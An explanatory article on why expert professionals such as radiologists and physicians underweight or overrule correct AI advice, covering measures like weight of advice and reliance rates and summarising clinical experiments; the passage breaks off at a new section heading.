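# Why expert professionals underweight and overrule correct AI advice

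## How wrongful rejection of AI advice is defined and measured

Radiologists, physicians and auditors increasingly work with AI systems that offer a second opinion, such as a suggested diagnosis or an estimate of an asset's value, while the professional keeps the final decision. For example, a radiologist sees no bleed on a head scan, the AI flags one, and the radiologist looks again but keeps the first reading and misses a real bleed. Researchers call this under-reliance, or in some papers disuse. The person reaches a wrong or worse answer because they rejected correct AI advice or gave it too little weight. The opposite failure is over-reliance, also called misuse or automation bias, in which the person reaches a wrong or worse answer because they followed incorrect advice.

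### Three moments and eight patterns

The radiologist's case has three steps: a first judgement, the AI's advice, and a final judgement that may revise the first. Psychologists call this sequence a "judge-advisor system" and used it to study advice between people long before they applied it to AI. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI. Of these, 20 collected a first answer before showing the advice, and 20 recruited lay people, so most of the terms below come from research on people without expertise in the task.

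Each of the three moments can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) write each pattern as a three-digit code, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The missed bleed is coded 010 because only the second moment was right.

| Code | First judgement | AI advice | Final judgement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance |
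| 011 | wrong | right | right | correct advice adopted |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | incorrect advice resisted |
| 111 | right | right | right | agreement, answer kept |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | agreement, right answer abandoned |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | error never corrected |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | error corrected without the AI's help |

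If a professional's final answer matches correct AI advice, they may have learned something from the AI or may have already held that view. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that nobody can tell which without a record of the professional's first answer. For the same reason, they leave out the last four rows of the table, where the AI only confirms what the person already concluded and nobody can observe whom the person relied on.

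About half of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use an older scheme that considers only the advice and the final answer, so they also count pattern 110 as under-reliance. This pattern is rare but does occur. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) showed 46 physicians in dermatology an AI assistant's answers to exam-style questions. The physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one 23 times. By subtraction from the published counts, 6 of those changes came after the assistant had agreed with them.

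### Weight of advice

Many professional judgements are numbers, and with numbers a person can accept advice in part. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Suppose an auditor values an asset at 40 million, the AI's estimate is 50 million, and the auditor settles on 43 million. The weight given to the advice is (43 − 40) / (50 − 40) = 0.3, meaning the auditor moved 30% of the way to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, 1 means adopting it, and 0.5 means settling midway between the two estimates.

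The fraction can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. An auditor who responded to the advice by dropping to 38 million would score −0.2. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, treats the measure as well defined only when the final judgement lies between the first one and the advice, as it did in over 95% of his trials. Small gaps between the first judgement and the advice cause more trouble. If the AI had proposed 41 million, a trivial rounding decision would move the weight from 0 to 1. Researchers therefore drop small gaps and cut off extreme values, and these choices can change the result considerably. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a weight of 0.38 on a company's AI forecasts after dropping gaps under five units and averaging over participants. Its pooled estimate, in which rounds with large gaps count for more, was 0.65.

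Average weights also hide how individuals use advice. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, report that individual weights often cluster around 0, 0.5 and 1. An average of 0.3 might come from ten auditors who each move 30% of the way toward the AI's estimate, or from seven who ignore it and three who copy it.

What weight would be high enough? Averaging, a weight of 0.5, is the standard benchmark, but *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (2015) limits it to cases where judge and adviser are equally competent, or where nobody knows which of them is better. In other cases the right weight depends on the size of each party's errors. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors independent, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

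s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the typical size of the professional's error and a that of the AI's. An AI whose errors are half as large as the auditor's deserves a weight of 0.8. One whose errors are twice as large deserves 0.2, and then the auditor who moved by 0.3 has moved too far. So a weight of advice on its own is never proof of under-reliance. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, found that general practitioners weighed their own estimates and those of a validated cancer-risk calculator about equally. Whether that was too little depends on how much better the calculator is than a general practitioner.

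Giving advice too little weight also doesn't always add much error. In Yaniv's study, students guessing the dates of historical events gave other students' guesses an average weight of 0.27, while the best weight in hindsight averaged 0.44. Most of the benefit came from using the second opinion at all, and raising every weight by the difference would have cut the remaining error by only 3 to 6%, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 30.

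### Adoption and resistance rates

For yes-or-no questions and diagnoses, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the professional switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the professional was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the professional kept their own answer, out of those where they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

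Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree about 30 scans. In 20 of them the AI is right, and the radiologist switches to its answer in 12, an adoption rate of 60%. In the other 10 the radiologist is right and keeps the original answer in 7, a resistance rate of 70%. Switching therefore corrects 12 errors and introduces 3, for a net gain of 9 correct answers. Always following the AI would have corrected 20 errors and introduced 10, for a net gain of 10. Switching only when the AI was right would have gained 20.

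The radiologist gained one fewer correct answer than copying the AI every time would have, even though neither rate looks alarming. The mix of cases matters as much as the rates do. If the AI were right in only 10 of the 30 disagreements, the same two rates would produce a net gain of zero, while copying would lose 10 answers. Like the radiologist, the physicians whom Chanda and colleagues studied would have done better by copying. They adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases and resisted incorrect advice in 31 of 48, for a net gain of 93 answers, compared with 123 from copying.

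Simpler statistics obscure this distinction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, for a total override rate of 30.5%. Richer displays of the advice raised the share of trials with the right response (accepting correct advice or overriding incorrect advice) from 61.8% to 66.9%. This increase came from participants accepting the AI's advice more often, with no detectable improvement in telling good advice from bad.

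*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures these two things separately. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two disagree, and under-reliance as a level below that of a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information. The radiologist above sided with the AI in 15 of 30 disagreements, a level of 50%. If the scans held enough information to settle every case, a rational reader would side with the AI in 20 and gain 20 answers. Someone who sided with it in only 15 but picked those 15 perfectly would gain 15. The radiologist gained 11 fewer answers than the rational reader, losing 5 by siding with the AI too seldom and 6 by siding with it in the wrong cases, so telling the radiologist to trust the AI more addresses only the first 5.

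Much depends here on the assumption about the scans. If nothing in them distinguished the AI's correct calls from its incorrect ones, the rational policy would be to follow the AI all 30 times, and the maximum net gain would be 10.

Cabitza and colleagues report an "appropriate reliance" score, which is easily confused with the two rates because of its name but differs from both. They divide by all cases, including those where the human and AI agreed. When the AI confirmed a right answer, they count it as a success only if the person's confidence went up. A physician who was right, saw the AI agree and felt as sure as before lowers the score. A low score therefore does not show what share of decisions were wrong.

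### Four reasons for not following the AI

A final answer that differs from correct advice can have quite different histories, and the literature often runs them together.

Neither the weight of advice nor the two rates apply when a professional never obtained the advice, for example because a physician didn't open the tool or asked it the wrong question. Guo and colleagues assume in their definition that the person consulted the AI before deciding.

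The professional may instead discount any outside opinion, not only an AI's. Students in Yaniv's research discounted advice from fellow students who were about as accurate as they were. His explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. When this leaves the final judgement too close to the first one, it is called self-anchoring.

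Algorithm aversion is a narrower concept, which means discounting advice more when it comes from an algorithm than when the same advice comes from a person. An experiment in which all the advice is presented as coming from an AI cannot detect it, even if participants give the advice very little weight, because there is no human adviser for comparison. The clean test is to give identical advice under two labels. *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* did this with 283 palliative-care clinicians, who estimated whether patients with advanced cancer would survive two weeks. All of them received estimates from the same prognostic model, but some believed that the advice came from another clinician. The weight of advice was 0.12 higher under the algorithm label, which is the reverse of aversion and is known as algorithm appreciation. Trust questionnaires cannot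 replace such a test, because they measure an attitude rather than whether people rely on the advice. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option.

Finally, the professional may have a good reason to disagree. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) mentions photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to err there. Similarly, a radiologist may dismiss an AI's alert after recognising the kind of artefact that sets off false alarms, and sometimes the alert will have been correct.

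### Hindsight and calibration

All the measures that sort answers into right and wrong share the weakness that they depend on a truth nobody knows at the moment of decision. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details and AI advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. If we judge by outcome, following the advice was appropriate only for the loan where it proved correct, although no lender could have told the two applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy. By their definition, reliance is appropriate if a person accepts the AI's recommendation when one should expect the AI to do better than the person, and rejects it otherwise.

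By that standard, the missed bleed at the start is weak evidence that rejecting the AI's advice was a mistake. If nine in ten of the AI's flags on scans like that one are false alarms, keeping the first reading may have been reasonable even though it turned out to be wrong. However, the harm from missing a bleed might still justify acting on a one-in-ten chance.

A long run of cases is better evidence. Where both kinds of error are equally harmful, one can take all the cases in which the professional overruled the AI and count how often each was right. In the example of 30 scans, the radiologist overruled the AI 15 times, and the AI was right in 8 of them. The radiologist therefore got one fewer answer right than copying the AI would have, but 8 out of 15 could easily be luck. If the AI had been right in 800 out of 1,500, luck would be a poor explanation, and the radiologist would have done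 better to defer to the AI in those cases as a group.

To follow a good strategy, the professional has to judge in advance whether they or the AI is more likely to be right. That judgment depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Of the claims that a person makes with 80% confidence, 80% should prove true. The same test applies to the probabilities that an AI attaches to its output. Suppose a radiologist feels 90% sure in a class of cases but is right in only 70% of them, while the AI reports 80% confidence and is right in 80%. If the radiologist goes by the stated numbers, they will keep their initial reading even though the AI is more likely to be right.

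Good calibration does not guarantee good choices about when to accept AI advice. A radiologist who reports 70% confidence in every reading, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. But because the confidence never varies, it cannot help identify which readings to change when the AI disagrees.

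## How often professionals reject correct AI advice

When an AI contradicts clinicians, they usually keep their own answer. Cabitza and colleagues pooled six simulated second-opinion studies with over 300 medical professionals and found that participants kept their first judgement in 72% of disagreements. Many of those judgements were right, so 72% is not the rate at which participants wrongly rejected advice, though the same data allow a rough estimate of that rate. In other experiments, physicians instead followed incorrect AI advice. Much of the conflict between these findings comes from how researchers set up the studies.

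### Six simulated second opinions

Twelve radiologists classified lesions on 120 knee MRI scans, which another radiologist had picked as hard cases. Seven orthopaedic specialists looked for fractures on 12 spinal X-rays, and 21 professionals at a hospital in Siena classified 20 heart recordings (ECGs). The other 274 participants, from across Europe, took part in three endoscopy studies of 30 cases each. The researchers simulated the AI and fixed its accuracy at 80% for the knee and endoscopy cases and 78% for the spinal X-rays. Everyone recorded a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 1 to 6, both before and after seeing the advice.

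Participants kept their answer in 87% of disagreements in the knee study and 56% in the spinal X-ray study. In the other four studies, the rate was between 68% and 74%.

To measure how much of this persistence did harm, Cabitza and colleagues calculate a self-anchoring score. It is the logarithm of an odds ratio that compares errors participants kept although the AI was right (010) with errors they corrected after seeing the AI's answer (011). A score of zero means both were equally common, and a positive score means participants kept more errors than they corrected. The score in the knee study was 1.8, which corresponds to participants adopting correct advice only about 15% of the time. The paper reports under-reliance in every study but one, which slightly overstates the evidence, since the uncertainty intervals for the ECG study and one of the endoscopy studies include zero.

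The exception was the spinal X-ray study, with a score of −1.3. Its participants corrected more than three errors for each one they kept. The AI was less accurate than the average participant, yet participants' accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points, more than in any other study. In the knee study, where participants deferred to the AI least, accuracy rose by 1 point. However, seven people reading 12 images each is a small sample.

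The paper gives two pooled values for self-anchoring, 0.56 in the text and 0.70 in its table. The first implies that participants left errors uncorrected about 1.75 times as often as they corrected them, and the second implies twice as often. Either way, they adopted correct advice only about a third of the time. The paper also gives two pooled values for the matching score on incorrect advice (−1.83 and −1.50), and both imply that participants resisted it more than 80% of the time.

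From the table's values one can reconstruct roughly what happened in 100 disagreements, if exactly one party was right in each:

- The AI was right in about 65. Participants switched in 22 of these and left 43 errors standing.
- The participant was right in about 35, and gave up the right answer in 6 of these.

Per 100 disagreements, participants gained a net 16 correct answers, whereas copying the AI every time would have gained 30. The AI contradicted the first judgement in 27% of all cases, so this gain amounts to about 4 points of accuracy overall. That is close to the 3.5 points in the paper's results, although the figure in its abstract is 2. The studies are too different for their pooled averages to support a more exact estimate, but the imbalance is large, with participants rejecting about two thirds of the correct advice and following less than a fifth of the incorrect advice.

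Other physicians have been much more willing to switch. In Chanda and colleagues' test on dermatology questions, physicians rejected correct advice in 61 of 171 cases (36%). The rate of wrongful rejection varies by task, and the spread is even wider across Cabitza's six studies. Their self-anchoring scores imply that participants rejected about 20% of correct advice on spinal X-rays and about 85% on knee scans.

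In the pooled analysis, Cabitza and colleagues report an "appropriate reliance" score of 28%, which they grade as poor. A right answer that the AI confirms counts toward this score only if the participant's confidence rises, so 28% is not the share of answers that were right. The AI agreed with the first judgement in 73% of cases, so a participant who settled every disagreement correctly but whose confidence never changed would score about 27% and also be graded poor.

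### The head scan trial

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, compared the harm from rejecting correct AI advice with the harm from accepting incorrect advice. Their participants were 50 radiologists and 75 novices (physicians from other specialties and medical trainees). Each participant checked the same 50 head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull in three sessions, held in random order: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that the AI was right in 80% of cases, or 40 of the 50 scans.

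Under-reliance on AI lowered diagnostic performance more than over-reliance did, and it was associated with high uncertainty. Yesil adds that clinicians often second-guessed correct advice on difficult scans and missed subtle bleeds. A second opinion is most useful on these scans.

How far does the 80/20 mix itself produce this ranking? By Yesil's account, under-reliance in the trial meant any final decision that conflicted with correct advice. The question was yes-or-no, so under that definition every mistake on the 40 scans with correct advice is a case of under-reliance, and every mistake on the other 10 is a case of over-reliance. Write u for the share of correct advice that a reader rejects and o for the share of incorrect advice that the reader follows. The number of errors is then

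40u from under-reliance and 10o from over-reliance,

and under-reliance costs more answers whenever u is more than a quarter of o. Take a reader who rejects 15% of correct advice and follows 50% of incorrect advice. This person is plainly too credulous, but makes 6 errors by rejecting advice and 5 by following it. If the AI were wrong on half the scans, the same habits would produce about 4 errors of rejection and 12 or 13 of acceptance.

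The ranking suggests that rejecting good advice causes more errors in total than accepting bad advice, provided that a hospital's AI is right about as often as the one in the trial. It does not show that clinicians are more inclined to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. If the AI were more accurate and clinicians kept the same habits, rejection would account for an even larger share of the errors. The six pooled studies are better evidence about inclination, because they found that participants rejected correct advice at a higher rate than they followed incorrect advice, and these rates do not depend on how many cases of each kind there were.

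Annotations reduced under-reliance, especially on difficult scans that showed a bleed. Yesil reports that correct, annotated advice multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with reading unaided (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). For a reader who gets 80% of scans right alone, that would mean about 88%. Because the comparison is with no AI at all, the figure includes the effect of the prediction itself and overstates what the annotations added. Readings with annotated advice were 1.8 seconds shorter on average, a difference that could be chance. Yesil attributes the lack of a clear time saving to readers checking the marked features.

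Annotations that make correct advice more convincing may do the same for incorrect advice. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 medical students and found that misleading AI explanations lowered their accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant gain over having no explanation. Clinicians in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 did best when they saw only the model's prediction, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Gaube and colleagues may have got a better result because an annotation on a brain scan points to a spot that the reader can inspect, which a fluent paragraph does not necessarily do. None of these experiments tested that possibility against other explanations.

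### Experiments that found over-reliance

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast imaging findings. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), the suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, to establish the system's credibility, and the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 81.3%, and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%.

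The experiment had a 70/30 mix of right and wrong suggestions, so these large drops may not contradict Gaube and colleagues, though they appear to. The table below applies the readers' accuracy rates to 40 mammograms, first with that mix and then with the 80/20 mix of the head scan trial.

| Readers | 70/30: errors after right suggestions | 70/30: errors after wrong suggestions | 80/20: errors after right suggestions | 80/20: errors after wrong suggestions |
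|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 5.7 | 9.6 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Moderately experienced | 5.2 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Very experienced | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 4.4 |

If 4 of the 12 wrong suggestions were corrected, errors from rejecting correct advice would equal errors from over-reliance among the less experienced readers and outnumber them among the very experienced ones. This assumes that readers would behave the same way with a slightly better AI. It also counts every mistake after a wrong suggestion as over-reliance, although a reader choosing among several categories can reject the suggestion and still be wrong.

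The mix does not explain everything. Inexperienced readers misrated 80% of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, while participants in the pooled studies followed less than 20% of incorrect advice. Part of this gap arises because the pooled figure covers only cases in which the participant had first been right, whereas Dratsch's readers would have misrated some mammograms unaided. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the mammography readers were more deferential.

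Bad advice from chatbots also does damage. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. One group had access to unaltered recommendations, while the other had access to recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

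The physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the three altered ones would be about 28 points. The training evidently did not protect the physicians from wrong advice. But both groups had access to AI, so the trial measures how much worse physicians do with wrong recommendations than with right ones. A physician who ignored all of ChatGPT's recommendations would have done equally well in either group, so comparing the groups cannot show how much good advice that physician ignored.

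*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) included no good AI advice. In two experiments, 223 people who identified themselves as physicians on a survey platform treated a series of 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

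In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of their label. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the first group should recover but only 48% of the second, so physicians withheld an effective drug from patients who needed it because of a false label. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

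The drug in the second experiment had no effect, as 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2. Their own treatment choices helped to obscure this, because someone who treats most of the patients with a favourable label sees many recoveries and has few untreated patients to compare them with.

These physicians had little reason to doubt the AI at first. They knew nothing about the disease, which was fictional, and nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may therefore have been sensible, though this justifies the physicians' behaviour with the first few patients better than the ratings after 60 patients. The experiments cannot show whether physicians accept wrong advice more often than they reject correct advice, because the AI never gave correct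 advice.

### Why studies disagree

The share of wrong advice was 20% in the head scan trial, 30% in the mammography experiment and 50% for the affected group in the chatbot trial. In the experiments with imaginary patients, the labels carried no information. Under-reliance was the more harmful error only at the low end of this range. Researchers studying automation bias have a good reason to plant many errors, since they would learn very little from an AI that is wrong once in 50 cases. But the resulting totals are a poor guide to practice with an AI that errs less often.

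What the professionals know matters as much as what the AI knows. To commit the kind of under-reliance coded 010, they must first be wrong while the AI is right. To abandon a right answer for a wrong one, they must first be right while the AI is wrong. If the professional is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, these situations arise with probability

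a(1 − h) for under-reliance and h(1 − a) for over-reliance.

When a professional and the AI are equally accurate, the professional has as many opportunities to reject a useful correction as to be misled. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the clinician's. A clinician who is right 60% of the time could reject a useful correction in 32 of every 100 cases and be misled in 12. For a clinician who is right 90% of the time, the numbers are 8 and 18. Harder cases therefore create more opportunities for under-reliance, as long as the AI handles them better than the clinician does.

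How often clinicians reject correct advice also depends on what makes the cases hard. HospiMedica reports that in the *Nature Medicine* study, AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle but worse when images contained atypical features or unrelated artefacts. Researchers will therefore tend to find clinicians rejecting good advice if a test set has mostly faint abnormalities, whereas the same clinicians would have more opportunities to follow bad advice if it had mostly odd images.

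Planted errors vary in how easy they are to spot. In a mammography study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, so the errors were plausible. If the shift had been three categories, radiologists would presumably have caught more of the errors, and the study would have found less automation bias with the same share of wrong advice.

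Whether professionals answer before seeing the AI's advice may also affect how often they reject it. Participants in all six of Cabitza's studies answered first, while the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment and the physicians with the imaginary patients had the advice in front of them as they decided. Answering first may make people more attached to their answer, and it gives them something to check the AI against. Both effects would lower over-reliance, but the attachment would also raise under-reliance. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared the two arrangements directly in people judging pairs of faces. Delaying the advice showed some potential to reduce over-reliance, but it also made under-reliance more likely, because participants rejected correct advice or never saw it. Overall accuracy stayed about the same.

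That result weakens the case for a popular remedy, requiring users to commit to a hypothesis before they see the AI's output, which HospiMedica mentions as a possible way to reduce over-reliance. If users follow less bad advice but ignore an equal number of valid corrections, total accuracy stays the same, although the requirement may still be worthwhile where following bad advice is the more dangerous mistake.

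People can still use AI advice after giving their own answer first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiology residents read mammograms alone and then again with AI output. They changed only 9.7% of their 2,230 readings, but their sensitivity, the share of suspicious findings they flagged, rose from 72.0% to 82.3% when measured against a panel of experts. A low revision rate therefore does not prove under-reliance, because most readings may not have needed revising.

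Finally, studies recruit people with different amounts of experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers with and without AI, a comparison the mammography experiment lacked. On scans where the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% of readings as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the share was 63% in both conditions. Each percentage is based on 30 readings, but the direction matches what Dratsch and colleagues found. Experience does not reliably protect readers, though. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) cite older research by Povyakalo and colleagues that found two opposite effects, which an average over all readers would have hidden. Computer prompts slightly raised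 the sensitivity of the least discriminating readers and lowered that of the six most discriminating ones by 14.5 percentage points.

### What each error costs

Counting all errors equally hides whether the AI did harm. A clinician who keeps a wrong first judgement against correct advice leaves the patient no worse off than without the AI, but if the clinician drops a right judgement for wrong advice, the AI has done harm. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system should therefore weigh the errors it corrects against the new ones it introduces. Under-reliance matters to that decision because it reduces the benefit, by roughly half in the pooled studies compared with copying the AI. It matters more to a hospital that already owns the system and wants to know how much benefit it is missing.

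Under-reliance and over-reliance also differ in their medical consequences. On a head scan, rejecting a correct alarm leaves a bleed untreated, while accepting a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary second look. When the AI marks a scan as clear, however, the danger lies in accepting its advice when it is wrong, while rejecting correct advice creates a false alarm. A study that finds more errors from under-reliance may therefore not show which kind of error harms more patients.

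## How radiologists combine AI probabilities with their own

A radiologist who keeps a wrong diagnosis despite correct AI advice may have ignored the advice, or considered it and adjusted too little. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 professional radiologists estimate how likely it was that a patient had a given finding, sometimes with an AI's estimate on the screen and sometimes without. The radiologists moved toward the AI's estimates but became no more accurate on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. The researchers attributed this to two errors: giving the AI's information too little weight, and treating it as independent of what the radiologist had already seen on the X-ray. The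 figures that follow are from the paper's November 2025 revision.

### Switching the AI on and off

The 324 cases were past patients of Stanford's healthcare system who had had a chest X-ray. Radiologists saw each X-ray either by itself or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. For each finding, they used a slider to give its probability and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormality of the heart or the space between the lungs).

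The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and made its predictions from the image alone. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy, looked at its output for 50 example patients and had to answer a set of comprehension questions correctly. Few radiologists expressed distrust of the AI in a survey at the end, with only 16% calling it inaccurate and 13% thinking it unlikely to help in practice.

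Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, all with at least ten years of experience. The panel saw the X-ray and the clinical history and gave their own probabilities. A finding counted as present if their average was above 50%, as it was for 14.7% of the judgements in the main analysis.

Radiologists differ greatly in skill, so comparing those who use AI with others who don't would need a very large sample. Having the same radiologist read each X-ray once with AI and once without solves that problem, but the radiologist may remember the case. The researchers combined three designs with different weaknesses.

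| Design | Radiologists | Cases each | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 cases under each of the four conditions, no patient twice | nobody reads the same case with and without AI |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | every case under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart | radiologists may remember cases |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | every case first without AI, then with it | a second look may help by itself |

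Radiologists in design 2 moved toward an AI prediction on the screen but not toward one they had seen in an earlier session, so memory does not seem to have mattered much. The reading without AI could come weeks after the reading with it, so "unaided reading" is a better name for it than "first judgement". Because the two readings took place in separate sessions, these radiologists were also not simply sticking to a number they had entered a minute earlier.

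### More accurate advice, no more accurate readings

The researchers compared the AI with the radiologists using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI's AUC was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's reading reached 0.88, better than 86% of them, so each contained information the other lacked.

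When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their average distance from the panel's verdict hardly changed. With a present finding scored as 1 and an absent one as 0, the distance from the verdict was 0.226 without AI or clinical history. AI raised it by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, so an average improvement of more than about 2% is unlikely. Readings with AI also took about 4% longer. Clinical history reduced the distance from the verdict by 4%, which suggests that radiologists can use helpful information that the AI lacks.

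The radiologists moved toward a more accurate adviser without becoming more accurate overall. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) explain in a later version of the paper that gains and losses cancelled. When the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, its help brought the radiologists closer to the panel. When it put the probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' own probabilities and their decisions about follow-up got worse. Between 60% and 80%, the radiologists improved, but this could be chance, and higher predictions were too rare to judge.

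The researchers also sorted the cases by the radiologist's unaided reading. AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This second comparison is less reliable because some of the pattern could be regression to the mean. If a radiologist gives a probability of 2% to a finding that is absent, a second reading of the same X-ray is likely to be somewhat higher, and so somewhat worse, even without AI. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem because the prediction is the same in both readings.

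The losses with middling predictions are the most informative result, because neither correct weighting nor underweighting alone can explain them. A person who weighs new information correctly should not expect to do worse for having received it, since they could always ignore it. Someone who gives good information half the weight it deserves should still benefit from it, though less than they could.

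### Log-odds and the updating equation

To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, the researchers fitted an equation that uses odds to describe how people revise probabilities. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 20% is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or one to four. Odds are convenient because new evidence multiplies them. If a particular AI prediction is nine times as common among patients with a finding as among patients without it, and is independent of everything the radiologist has seen, it multiplies the radiologist's odds by nine.

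Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds. It is 0 at a probability of 50%, negative below that and positive above. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then says that the new log-odds equal the old log-odds plus the logarithm of the evidence. The equation that the researchers fitted adds two weights:

final log-odds = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × own log-odds

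The weight b applies to the AI's information, and the weight d applies to the radiologist's own view. Someone who follows Bayes' rule gives both a weight of 1. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when b is smaller than d, and automation bias when b is larger. In the version of the model that best fit the data, b was 0.26 and d was 0.87.

Consider a radiologist whose own view is 20% and who then receives independent AI evidence of nine to one in favour of the finding.

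| | Log-odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | −1.39 | 0.25 | 20% |
| AI's evidence | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | |
| Correct answer (b = 1, d = 1) | 0.81 | 2.25 | 69% |
| Estimated radiologist (b = 0.26, d = 0.87) | −0.63 | 0.53 | 35% |

The correct answer is 69%, and the estimated radiologist stops at about 35%. A little of even that movement has nothing to do with the AI. A d below 1 pulls every view toward 50%, which by itself would take the radiologist from 20% to 23%. (The fitted equation also has a constant term, which these examples set to zero.)

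This radiologist would look very different if judged by weight of advice. If 10% of patients have the finding, evidence of nine to one puts the AI's own probability at 50%. Moving from 20% to 35% then covers half the distance to the AI's estimate, which matches the usual benchmark of averaging. But the correct answer of 69% is higher than either estimate, because the radiologist and the AI have each found separate reasons to put this patient above the 10% base rate, and those reasons add up. Reaching 69% would take a weight of advice of about 1.6. Averaging makes sense for two estimates of an asset's value, but it can adjust far too little when two probabilities rest on different evidence.

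### When the AI has seen the same shadow

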